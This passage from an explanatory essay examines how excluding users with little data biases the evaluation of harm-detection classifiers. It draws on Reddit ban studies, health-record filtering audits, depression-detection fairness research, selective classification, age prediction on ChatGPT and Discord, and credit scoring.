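To measure this, Tessa and colleagues would have to test the same classifier with the removed users included. The paper has no such test. They do acknowledge that the study covers people who were particularly active in the banned communities, and that the classifiers might do worse on very different users.

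If the outliers had been kept, about 59 of the 297 would have been in the test set, which held a fifth of the users. Accuracy would have been 0.898 if the classifier had been wrong about all 59, and 0.916 if it had been right about all of them. Removing them from the test set therefore can't have raised accuracy by more than about 1.6 percentage points, although removing outliers from the training data may also have changed what the classifier learned.

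The same calculation is useless for the monthly rule. Over all 194,000 users, accuracy could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.99.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If 24% of the excluded users left, as in the least active group, and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, its precision on them would be 0.78, higher than the 0.66 it had on kept users. The rule probably lowered the base rate by removing a group with a higher share of leavers, whereas the filter in the PAN data raised it by removing mostly harmless people. But the classifier would have less information about many of the excluded users, so its error rates would probably change.

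A test on unfamiliar communities gives some idea of how much the error rates can change. For each of the 15 communities, Tessa and colleagues trained a classifier on the other 14 and tested it on the one left out. On average, F1 for leavers fell from 0.695 to 0.412 and accuracy from 0.914 to 0.777, a loss they call moderate. For r/ChapoTrapHouse, which had about half of all users, precision was 0.11 and accuracy 0.37.

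This test added another minimum by counting people as members of a community only if they had written more than ten comments there. The number of users in r/TheNewRight fell from 729 to 144. If results vary this much among people who commented every month, 0.914 is a poor estimate for the 177,000 people who did not comment every month.

An earlier study, *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021), also tried to predict who would leave after a ban, using the number of posts and comments each active user had made in each community. It reported a "modest" area under the ROC curve, whereas Tessa and colleagues report 0.93. The two studies used different features and different definitions of leaving, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the exclusions.

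Finding out would be much easier for Reddit than for grooming. Anyone can see whether a Reddit user kept commenting, so no moderator has to judge the case. Researchers could take a random sample of 1,000 excluded users, collect their comments from before and after the ban, and estimate the classifier's accuracy on them to within about three percentage points.

### Minimums in mental-health and gambling data

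The mental-health studies mentioned earlier set minimums per person, whereas the PAN filter set one per conversation. A rule that counts only posts with symptom language, like the one in the study of depressive symptoms on Twitter, is riskier than one that counts all posts. It excludes depressed people who rarely mention symptoms, and a classifier that looks for symptom language is especially likely to miss those people. Recall measured on the people who remain could therefore be much too high, even if the rule excluded few people.

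Requiring a minimum amount of data is also risky when the outcome being studied cuts a person's record short. Someone who dies by suicide soon after joining a platform leaves few posts, so a study of suicide risk that requires 50 posts may exclude that person.

The same thing could happen with gambling. Suppose a betting company's researchers want to identify customers at risk of harm, and they use a request to be barred from the site as the sign of harm. If they require 30 days of betting, they will exclude anyone who lost their savings in the first weekend and asked to be barred on Monday. If they then remove outliers by amount lost, they may also exclude the customers with the largest losses.

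## Checking which groups an exclusion removes

An exclusion rule can remove members of one group much more often than members of another, even if the rule isn't based on group membership. Suppose a platform has 8,000 users in group A and 2,000 in group B, and its engineers test a classifier only on users with at least ten text messages. Many people in group B prefer voice chat, so the rule keeps 80% of group A but only 50% of group B.

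| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Kept users | 6,400 | 1,000 | 7,400 |
| Share kept | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Harmful users | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmful users kept | 340 | 40 | 380 |
| Harmful share of kept users | 5.3% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Harmful share of excluded users | 3.8% | 6.0% | 4.6% |

To find such a difference, the engineers can take these steps:

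1. Count the members of each group before any exclusion, and again after every rule.
2. Calculate the share of each group that the rule keeps.
3. Compare each share with that of a reference group, usually the largest group whose membership is known.
4. Calculate a range of uncertainty for the difference.
5. Within each group, compare how common the harm is among kept and excluded users.

In the example, group B shrinks from 20% of users to 13.5%. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) call this "exclusion amplification" when the group was already underrepresented. They found it in a filter that removes poorly matched image-caption pairs from web data.

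Reporting the share kept in each group is best, because a single ratio can mislead. If a rule keeps 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of the shares kept is close to 1, but people in the second group are twice as likely to be excluded.

A platform that knows every user's group can calculate the exact share of each group that the rule keeps, but one that has to ask a sample of users can only estimate it. Suppose 400 people from group A and 100 from group B answer, and the rule keeps 320 (80%) from group A and 50 (50%) from group B. The estimated difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 41. If only 20 people from group B had answered and the rule kept ten of them, the interval would be about 8 to 52.

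Comparing harm among kept and excluded users matters most for recall. The exclusion rule removes 15% of the harmful users in group A and 60% of those in group B. The overall rates don't show this difference, because harm is about equally common among kept users (5.1%) and excluded users (4.6%). If the classifier catches 80% of the harmful users who remain in each group, and the platform treats excluded users as safe, recall is 68% for group A and 32% for group B, but a test on kept users alone would give 80% for both.

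This step requires labels for some excluded users, and a small group needs its own sample. A random sample of 200 from all excluded users would contain only about 77 from group B.

The engineers should also count each person once. *Spatial bias in quality of estimated delivery date records* compared how complete pregnancy records were across racial groups, counting pregnancies, then repeated the tests with one pregnancy per patient. It also broke the results down by race and location together. A platform where some people have several accounts could repeat its tests with one account per person.

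### Nineteen filters on hospital records

The largest audit of this kind comes from medicine. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 filters to the records of about 12 million patients in four databases. Two came from hospital systems, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Columbia University in New York, and two from research programs, All of Us in the United States and UK Biobank. The filters required, for example, a recorded diagnosis, an outpatient visit or a minimum period of observation. They applied each filter separately, so the results don't show the combined effect of several filters.

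They name Black patients as the group most affected in three of the databases: Cedars-Sinai, Columbia and UK Biobank. At Cedars-Sinai, Black patients lost significantly more than white patients under 16 of the 19 filters. The detailed results for Columbia differ slightly from the summary, with American Indian and Alaska Native patients losing the most under 18 filters and Black patients coming second under 16.

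The filters most similar to a minimum account history required a minimum time between a patient's first and last records. At Cedars-Sinai, 56% of patients met a one-week minimum, and 18% met a six-year minimum. As the required time increased, every other racial group shrank relative to white patients.

Acitores Cortina and colleagues tested each difference by comparing one group with white patients. Before filtering, Black patients made up 15.8% of the Black and white patients at Cedars-Sinai. If a filter affected both groups equally, that share would stay about the same. The researchers calculated how likely the observed change would be by chance, and used a stricter threshold because they made many comparisons.

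With this many patients, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, such as a filter keeping 40% of white patients and 39.5% of Black patients. The count of 16 filters therefore shows that losses were uneven, but not by how much. Six of the filters also selected patients by age, for example those with a diagnosis at 65 or older. A group with a smaller share of older patients would lose proportionally more people under that filter even if everyone's records were complete.

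All of Us, which recruits people whom medical research has often left out, had the most even losses across groups. Several filters removed almost nobody, so they could hardly create a gap between groups. The outpatient filter, for instance, kept 99.7% of participants. Acitores Cortina and colleagues see the even losses as evidence that a dataset can be both diverse and complete, but the one-week observation filter kept only 1.8% of participants, so the data were far from complete by that measure.

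### People whose group is unknown

In both hospital databases, the filters removed a larger share of patients with no recorded race than of any other group. These patients made up 36% of the total at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia, so they lowered the average share of patients kept. As a result, nearly every group with a recorded race kept more of its patients than average under nearly every filter. Someone who compared each group with all patients, instead of with white patients, could conclude that the filters hadn't hurt any of these groups.

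A likely reason is that people who rarely visit a hospital have fewer chances to give their race. The shortage of data that leads to their exclusion then also keeps them out of the audit. Platforms that guess a user's group from posts have the same problem, because a user who has written three messages gives them little to guess from.

The engineers can at least calculate how much the unknown users could change the share of a group that a rule keeps. Suppose a rule keeps 600 of the 1,000 people known to be in group B and 200 of the 1,000 people whose group is unknown. If all 800 excluded unknown users belong to group B and the 200 kept ones don't, the rule keeps 600 of the group's 1,800 members, or 33%. If only the 200 kept ones belong to it, the rule keeps 800 of 1,200, or 67%. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 67%, compared with the 60% calculated from known members.

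Asking a random sample of the unknown users would narrow this range, if they answer. Another option is to use people's descriptions of themselves. *AboutMe* (2024) used website authors' self-descriptions to study who loses text under ten filters for quality and English. Some of those filters set a minimum document length. Self-descriptions are probably more reliable than guesses from writing style, but people who write little are less likely to describe themselves.

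### Why the data are missing

Excluding people with little data can raise or lower the share of the remaining people who have the condition the classifier is meant to detect, depending on why some people have little data. In hospitals, sick people have more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anesthesia. Anesthesia staff had rated each patient's health from class 1 (healthy) to class 4 (a disease that constantly threatens life). The researchers counted the days in the previous year on which each patient had laboratory results or medication orders.

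After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1 (95% confidence interval 4.41 to 5.77). For medication orders, the ratio was 6.85. Requiring a minimum amount of data would therefore favor sick patients. It could also exclude many patients, since 54% had no medication orders.

The unadjusted difference in laboratory results was smaller, 9.4 days against 2.9. Patients can also have many tests for reasons other than sickness. Those whose main diagnosis concerned pregnancy or childbirth averaged 6.3 days, more than most other diagnostic groups. Everyone in the study had anesthesia, so the study cannot measure how little data there is about people who never go to a hospital.

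Rusanov and colleagues needed a measure of health that didn't depend on how much data a patient had. The staff's rating was close to that because it drew on examinations and conversations as well as records. This approach is worth copying on a platform, where reports from other users come closer to such a measure than labels based only on a person's messages.

A person with a thin medical record may have poor access to care rather than good health, as Acitores Cortina and colleagues point out. Online, people with less data may even be in worse health than those with more. *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* cites a finding by De Choudhury and others that people's social activity fell before the onset of depression. Researchers who require 20 posts in the past month may therefore exclude people who are posting less because they are becoming depressed.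 Requiring 20 posts over the life of the account is less risky, because many of these people would have posted enough before their activity fell.

*Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues, 2025) formally defines three statistical terms for how data come to be missing. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of being missing is the same for everyone. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on things the researchers have recorded, such as the age of an account. If it also depends on things they haven't recorded, such as depression in someone who stopped posting, the data are missing not at random.

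If account age is the only reason some users have little data, a team can compare kept and excluded accounts of the same age, or give more weight to kept accounts of the ages that the rule often removes. But if people become less active because of depression, reweighting by account age won't fix the problem, and data on the kept users won't reveal it. The team then has to get information about the excluded people from another source.

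### Who has little data online

Many users mostly read rather than post. Bestvater (2024), in *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*, found that only 52% of American adults on TikTok had ever posted a video. The median person who posted had six public videos, so requiring more than six would keep at most about a quarter of users. The share who had ever posted did not differ significantly by gender, education or political party. A minimum of one video would therefore probably not remove many more people from one of these groups than another, but a higher minimum might, because groups with the same share of posters can have different shares of frequent posters.

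On Twitter, women were 65% of the most prolific tenth of American adult users and 48% of the rest (Pew Research Center, 2019), so about half of all these users were women. A rule that kept only the most prolific tenth would have kept about 13% of women and 7% of men. Few researchers would set a minimum that high, but the median user posted only twice a month, so a typical user could need two years to reach even 50 posts.

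The share of people who post may also be falling. In *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reports that 49% of UK adult social media users said they actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom calls the trend only indicative because the survey method changed. If the decline is real, a minimum amount of data that was reasonable to require a few years ago now excludes more people.

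None of these figures covers private messages, which a grooming classifier would usually take as input, and someone who never posts a video may still send many of them.

*“Left on read” examining social media users’ lurking behavior* describes research in which people entering an unfamiliar community watched others to learn how it worked before writing anything themselves. It also describes reading without posting as a way to protect one's privacy. A platform knows when each account started, so it can easily compare how many new and old accounts a minimum would remove. Neither point about lurking shows which demographic groups would be removed.

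*Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) gives more direct evidence about people who write in less common forms of a language. Blodgett and O'Connor tested programs that identify the language of a tweet. They selected tweets typical of African-American or white writers, based on the words used and census data for the places the tweets were sent from. Nearly all the tweets were in English. Among tweets of at most five words, Twitter's own program recognized 54.0% of the African-American tweets as English and 73.7% of the white ones. With 2,500 tweets in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this 19.7-point gap is about 17 to 22 points.

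Requiring a minimum number of messages can make this gap much wider. Suppose two people each write 15 tweets of at most five words, and researchers keep only users with at least ten tweets that the program labels as English. If the program's errors are independent, the person whose tweets pass at the higher rate has an 82% chance of staying in the test, and the other has a 24% chance. Real users also write longer tweets, which reduces the difference. For tweets of six to ten words, the program recognized 87.5% of the African-American tweets and 91.5% of the other group's, and above 15 words it did slightly better on the African-American tweets.

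The tweets are from 2013, and language detectors have probably improved. But *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) still calls it common practice to remove text when a detector's confidence that it is English falls below a chosen threshold. Its warning that this removes all non-standard English is too strong, because more than half of even the shortest tweets passed. A team can measure the loss on its own platform by having people read a sample of the messages the detector rejected.

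Neither Bestvater nor Ofcom gives figures on people who delete posts or share accounts. Ofcom did find that some of the roughly 20 people it interviews in depth prefer posts that disappear, such as Instagram Stories. A classifier that uses only permanent posts would have little of their writing to work with. Deletion could also be a sign of harm, such as when someone sends threats and then removes them, so a platform should check whether deleted messages count toward its minimum.

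Shared accounts cause a different problem, because several people's messages can together reach the minimum even when no one person has written enough. The account may then have no single correct label or demographic group. Excluding known shared accounts from an audit of groups is reasonable, as long as the team reports how many there are.

### Does depression detection work equally well for everyone?

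Even if a rule keeps equal shares of two groups, the classifier may work less well for one of them. Researchers have studied this for depression. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, trained classifiers on two collections of Twitter users, about half of whom had said they had a diagnosis of depression. F1 varied widely between groups:

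| | CLPsych | Multitask |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Women of color | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Men of color | 0.76 | 0.45 |

F1 scores of 0.41 and 0.45 are very poor, because a program that flags everyone scores 0.67 when half of the group is depressed. Women of color had the lowest score in one collection and the highest in the other, so the results are less consistent than Aguirre and colleagues' conclusion that the classifiers generally do worse on people of color. The groups were small, and the CLPsych training data had no Hispanic men.

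The audit by Aguirre and colleagues also excluded people, keeping only users with at least 100 tweets for CLPsych. For the main results in both collections, it kept only users whose race and gender another program could infer from their tweets with more than 95% confidence. Among the remaining users, the average number of tweets did not differ significantly between groups, so a shortage of tweets is unlikely to explain the gaps. But this doesn't show whether the 100-tweet minimum removed more people from some groups than from others.

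Giving each group equal weight in training made the Multitask results more even across groups, mostly by lowering them. F1 for men of color rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, while F1 for white women fell from 0.84 to 0.69. This approach used fewer people, which may explain some of the decline.

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024, *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*) had better information about race because participants reported it themselves. They matched 434 Black and 434 white Facebook users by age and gender, and trained models to predict the severity of each person's depression from their posts. The correlation between predicted and reported severity was 0.39 for white participants but 0.13 for Black participants, even when the model was trained only on other Black participants. Given the sample sizes, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.31 to 0.47 and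 0.04 to 0.22, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The amount of text is not a good explanation either, since the median Black participant had written about 12,600 words and the median white participant about 14,300. Use of words like "I" and "me", which other studies had linked to depression, increased with depression severity among white participants but not among Black participants.

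Before matching, Rai and colleagues removed people with fewer than 300 words, which cut the sample from 2,179 to 2,121, of whom 438 were Black. They don't report the race of the 58 people removed. If all 58 were Black, the rule kept 88% of Black participants and every white participant. If none were, it kept every Black participant and 97% of white participants. The rule may therefore have been slightly unfair to either group, or to neither, and counts of the Black and white participants removed would have shown which.

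Depression may still affect how Black people write, despite the low correlation. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that because Facebook posts are public, people who face prejudice may save feelings of depression for private settings. If so, requiring more public posts per user wouldn't help much, because the relevant messages would be elsewhere. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, also questions the study and raises the possibility of using newer models.

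In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on transcripts of clinical interviews. Given one labeled example, it had a recall of 0.81 for women and 0.74 for men, a gap of 0.07, compared with a gap of 0.14 for an older type of model. Neither more examples nor an instruction to treat people equally removed the differences between racial groups.

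But only three of the Hispanic participants had depression. Even if a model identified all three, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 29% to 100%. To estimate a recall of about 70% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 80 people with depression from each group.

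## Deciding what happens to people the system cannot score

Users excluded from an evaluation are usually still on the platform, and errors can affect them in two ways. The platform may run the classifier on them anyway, even though its builders fitted the model and chose the flagging threshold without them. Or it may leave them unscored and apply a default decision.

### A threshold chosen for other people

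A model trained without users who have little data may be inaccurate for them, but the threshold can cause errors even if the model is sound. A classifier might, like Sentinel, measure the skewness of a user's risk scores. Without a correction for length, that skewness can't exceed the value given earlier for a history with a single alarming message. If the engineers pick a threshold of 3 because it works well on long histories, the classifier can't flag anyone with fewer than 12 messages. The platform in effect treats these people as safe, even though it records them as scored.

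A classifier that uses averages may err in the other direction. Suppose it flags anyone when more than 20% of their messages look abusive, and it wrongly labels as abusive one in ten messages from a harmless user who jokes a lot. If these errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging this user is about 8% after five messages and less than 0.1% after 100.

A team can look for both problems without labels by plotting the share of users flagged against the number of messages they have written. If the classifier flags almost none of the users with short histories, or a surprisingly large share of them, those users may need their own threshold, which the team would need labels to choose.

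### What to do with users who get no score

The platform in the earlier example had 4,000 excluded users, 150 of them harmful. Treating all of them as safe takes no extra work, but the victims of the 150 suffer from the error. The company may not notice, because a child who doesn't recognize grooming won't report it, whereas adults who lose access to something tend to complain. Anyone who learns the minimum amount of data needed for a score can also stay below it by opening new accounts.

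Treating all unscored users as harmful misclassifies the 3,850 harmless ones instead. How bad this is depends on the restriction, since hiding adult content from a newcomer does much less damage than a ban. There are about 26 harmless users for every harmful one, so if the restriction stops the harm, this default is better than treating everyone as safe only when missing a harmful user is more than 26 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. The ongoing problems are mostly appeals and newcomers who give up and leave.

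Waiting for more data suits people who will soon write more. Someone who sends two messages a day reaches a ten-message minimum in five days, and the platform only has to rescore accounts as they grow. But the platform still has to decide how to treat that person during those five days. Many people who mostly read will never reach the minimum, and neither will an offender who discards each account after a few messages.

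A simpler model can use information that exists even for newcomers, such as reports from other users or the hours when an account is active. The behavior classifier in the bot study described earlier suggests that this can work. The team must then maintain two classifiers, and it needs labeled examples of users with little data to test the simpler one. The simpler model wrongly flags harmless people who resemble offenders in a few crude ways, perhaps because they work night shifts.

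Human review is the most expensive option. At five minutes per account, 4,000 accounts take 333 hours, and moderators would read about 27 accounts for every harmful user they contain. Moderators would also make mistakes, because they see the same few messages that the classifier had. If they read private messages, harmless users lose some privacy even when the moderators decide correctly. Using the simpler model to choose which accounts they review is more practical. If it selects 300 accounts, the work takes 25 hours, but the platform still needs a default for the other 3,700.

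### Classifiers that decline uncertain cases

A team can use selective classification, in which the classifier scores only the cases where its confidence is high, instead of setting a minimum amount of data. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a common procedure, in which the team chooses a target coverage and then finds the confidence threshold that achieves it. The team should choose the threshold using data that include users with little data. If it sets the threshold to cover 90% of the 6,000 kept users, but only half of the 4,000 excluded users meet it, the classifier will score 74% of all users.

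Declining the uncertain cases usually makes the remaining decisions more accurate on average, but some groups may not benefit. Here is an invented example with 10,000 people:

| | Right and wrong, everyone scored | Accuracy | Right and wrong, uncertain cases declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 8,100 and 900 | 90% | 5,400 and 100 | 98% |
| Smaller group | 400 and 600 | 40% | 100 and 200 | 33% |
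| Everyone | 8,500 and 1,500 | 85% | 5,500 and 300 | 95% |

When the classifier declines uncertain cases, overall accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but accuracy for the smaller group falls by seven. In that group, the classifier is more often confident when it is wrong than when it is right, so it discards a larger share of its correct answers than of its wrong ones.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that this happens with real data. They used five datasets on which earlier researchers had seen models rely on misleading clues. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube in an X-ray instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom are undiagnosed and need its help most.

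Jones and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on each dataset and raised the confidence threshold step by step. They divided the cases into groups by true label and misleading clue, and tracked the group that started with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Misleading clue | Accuracy for the worst group as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA photos | Hair color | Gender | Fell |
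| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
| Waterbirds photos | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Tube or other support device | Rose and fell |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation | Rose more slowly than for other groups |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, when the model declined to classify half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the group with the next lowest. A different way of measuring confidence gave similar results.

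They also calculated what would happen if the model gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but the cases it declined were spread at random across the groups. In the invented example above, the smaller group would keep about 259 right answers and 120 wrong ones, an accuracy of 68% instead of 33%. On the real datasets too, the worst group did substantially worse than it would have under this random spread.

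Matching it is difficult because the model has to decline a larger share of cases from a group with more errors. Jones and colleagues prove that if a model gets 20% of one group wrong and 5% of everyone else, a match requires it to decline at least four times as large a share of the first group when it starts declining cases. This condition rarely held in their simulations. They also show that, for many bell-shaped distributions of confidence, declining cases raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%.

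### How far this applies to users with little data

The results of these experiments are relevant to harm detection because each group has only one true label. Accuracy for patients with fluid but no tube is therefore the classifier's recall among those it scored. If a hospital treated the patients the classifier declined to score as healthy, recall for the whole group would be even lower.

But Jones and colleagues classified photos, X-rays and short texts, not people with histories of different lengths. They also chose datasets known to contain misleading clues, so the gaps are probably larger than in a typical application.

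Confidence may also be a poor way to identify users with little data when harm is rare. If 3.75% of excluded users are harmful and a classifier has no other information about them, it could be 96% confident that each one is harmless. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it would score them all as safe and never decline to give a score. A platform that wants to treat newcomers differently therefore has to check how much data it has about them as well as the classifier's confidence.

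### Later findings and attempted repairs

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites several other studies in which uncertainty was concentrated in underrepresented groups. In the paper's model, the classifier declines uncertain cases, and a human decides them without seeing its prediction. If most of these cases come from one group, its members get decisions made without the software's help much more often than other people do. Whether this hurts them depends on how good the human decisions are.

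*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) examines coverage, the share of each group that a classifier scores. It proves that coverage is equal across groups at every threshold only if confidence has the same distribution in every group. Coverage can still match at one threshold by coincidence, so a team that changes its threshold should check again. In tests on Waterbirds with three image models, one of two confidence measures produced a larger coverage gap for all three, but on a second dataset neither measure was consistently better. Equal coverage doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. Under the condition that Jones and colleagues proved, requiring equal coverage could even prevent the worst group from catching up in accuracy.

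The most effective repair in the Jones experiments was to train new models with group DRO, a method that minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst, before letting them decline any cases. These models started with much smaller gaps between groups, and accuracy for the worst group rose consistently as they declined more cases, though small gaps from the random comparison remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Group DRO requires group labels for the training data, which platforms often don't have. A team always knows how many messages a user has written, so it could try using short and long histories as the groups, but the experiments did not test this.

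Letting a classifier decline some cases can also make it fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that some fairness criteria, such as equal error rates across groups, can't always be met if the classifier has to decide every case. It also cites algorithms by Yin and colleagues that balance declined cases across groups. It objects that researchers usually check existing methods only on broad groups, while declining by confidence affects small subgroups most. It proposes deciding uncertain cases in a small subgroup according to the broader groups its members belong to. This gives everyone a decision, but probably the wrong one for a subgroup that really differs from the rest.

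### Age prediction on ChatGPT and Discord

Platforms that estimate users' ages have to choose a default for accounts they are unsure about. By September 2025, before its age-estimation system existed, OpenAI had chosen the more restricted version. Since OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users whom the system estimates to be under 18 get a separate version that limits sexual and violent content and steers people who seem to be taking shortcuts on homework toward a study mode. An adult student whom the system misjudges may therefore get reminders to use the study mode too.

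Leaving the teen version of ChatGPT can be harder for a new user than for a longtime one. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction moved them out of the adult version. In other situations, they have to check whether verification is available, because not every account has it. An adult whose new account started in the teen version may therefore be unable to leave it, although OpenAI said in January 2026 that people wrongly placed there would always have a fast way to confirm their age. Verification requires a selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.

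OpenAI gives no error rates, for new accounts or overall, in its January announcement, its help page or its August launch post. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. The figure is not broken down by account age. If the default works as OpenAI describes, the system treats new accounts as belonging to minors more often, so it may misclassify less than 12% of minors with new accounts. The errors would then fall on adults with new accounts.

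Readers would also need to know what share of adults the system mistakes for minors to judge it, because a system that put everyone in the teen version would never mistake a minor for an adult. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults placed in teen mode, many of whom objected to giving more personal details to get out, but the complaints don't measure how common the mistake is.

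Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, combines waiting with a mild restriction. According to its help page, people whose accounts don't yet provide enough information can still message friends, join voice calls and use servers without age restrictions. They get extra protections in the meantime, and must confirm their age if they want age-restricted content immediately. This is a sensible default for harmless newcomers, who can still do most of what they joined to do. It protects less against an adult posing as a child, who may want to be treated as a teenager.

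The help page says that "a small percent" of accounts are in the wrong age group and gives no separate figure for new accounts. In September 2026, Discord said that more than 90% of users would not be asked to confirm their age. That figure does not measure accuracy, because it would include any 15-year-old whom the system mistook for an adult.

In February, Discord had promised to publish its method before the global launch. AppleInsider noted at the time that the company had not yet shared the system's accuracy but planned to report how many users it asked to verify their age. Those counts wouldn't reveal the error rate, since minors whom the system misclassifies as adults have no reason to verify.

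An appeal process also burdens the people who use it. In February, not long after a breach involving age-verification data, the digital rights group EFF warned that some Discord users would have to submit an ID or a face scan if the software failed to infer their age. By September, Discord was advertising methods that require neither.

### Credit scores for people with short histories

In US lending, some people get no credit score and others get an unreliable one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2025) estimates that 87.5% of adults had a score in December 2020, the date of its most recent figures. Another 5.9% had a credit record with no recent activity, 3.9% had a record with too little information, and 2.7% had no record at all. In total, about 32 million adults had no score.

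The CFPB avoids calling the unscored records "unscorable" because a different scoring model might score them. It has not yet published the 2020 figures by demographic group.

In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in 2010. It later discovered that its data had accidentally left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, and it corrected the estimate to 13.5 million. Most of the people it had missed still had no credit score, so the share of adults with a score rose only from 80.7% to 81.6%.

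People with thin records may get a score that predicts poorly. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit reports for 50 million people to compare how well a common credit score predicted default for different groups. For rejected mortgage applicants, they looked at repayment of other debts, such as car loans. The area under the ROC curve was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants.

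Training a separate model for each group or giving the groups different weights in training barely reduced the difference. Differences in the credit records, such as fewer loans or fewer years of history, explained about half of it. Similarly, if a platform builds a special model for users with little data, that model may do no better than the main one if it uses the same few messages.

Blattner and Nelson also simulated what would happen if scores were equally reliable for everyone and nothing else in the mortgage market changed. The gap in approval rates between disadvantaged applicants and others shrank by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people it would have made economic sense to accept in the first place, so unreliable scores in this market were also leading lenders to turn away good customers.

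Waiting for more data doesn't help if the default prevents people from producing any. Blattner and Nelson point out that people who can't get credit now will have less information in their credit reports later, which makes their future scores less reliable. The same could happen on a platform whose classifier reads only public posts, if newcomers can't post in public groups until they have been scored.

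## Deciding whether an exclusion is justified

A team can judge an exclusion from the training data by testing the classifier on everyone, and drop the exclusion if the results get worse. But when people are excluded from the test itself, results on the remaining users can't show whether the exclusion was justified.

A team can justify leaving an account out of a test if the account is outside the target population, if the platform applies the same exclusion when it uses the classifier, or if the record is wrong. In each case, the team should set the exclusion rule without looking at labels or results, and should claim accuracy only for the kind of users it tested.

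### Reasons for leaving an account out

Whether an account is in the target population depends on what the classifier is for, not on how the account's data look. A simple check is whether the platform would act if the classifier flagged the account. It wouldn't ban the accounts its own engineers use to test the software, so the evaluation can exclude them. Keeping them might inflate the score. Suppose a classifier catches 36 of 60 real harassers, and the test set also includes 40 accounts that engineers created to send the same abusive message. If the classifier catches all 40, recall rises from 0.60 to 0.76.

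Excluding borderline cases usually fails this check, because the system will have to classify them too. Kapoor and Narayanan put an autism study that excluded such cases in the same category as studies that test a model in one place and claim it is accurate in others.

An exclusion is also reasonable if the platform will apply the same rule when it uses the classifier, as long as the test counts excluded harmful users as missed if the platform would treat them as safe. The rule must also apply at the same point in a user's history. Researchers usually collect full histories, so a person who passes a ten-message minimum may have 400 messages in the test, while the platform would first score that person after ten. The test should therefore cut each history at the point where the platform would make its decision. The rule also cannot use anything the platform learns later, such as which accounts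 it eventually banned as bots.

A team needs more evidence that a record is wrong than its distance from other people's records. *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data*, a paper on perception experiments, recommends excluding outliers only when independent evidence, such as the experimenter's own observations, confirms the problem. On a platform, a server log might show that an account never sent the 5,000 messages in its record. Even then, the team should repair the record if it can and keep the person. If the fault still occurs, the classifier will receive more records like it, so the test should include some.

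### Rules chosen after seeing the results

Researchers can usually defend many exclusion rules. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, looked at the rules for excluding reaction times in about 30 psychology articles. Some researchers excluded responses slower than 1,000 milliseconds, others only those slower than 5,000, and many used cut-offs in between. None of these choices was necessarily wrong, so a researcher could pick the one that gave the best result and still justify it. Researchers have the same freedom when they set a minimum number of posts per user anywhere from five to 50.

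Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment with 20 students to show where such freedom can lead. Students who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than those who heard another song. The result was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

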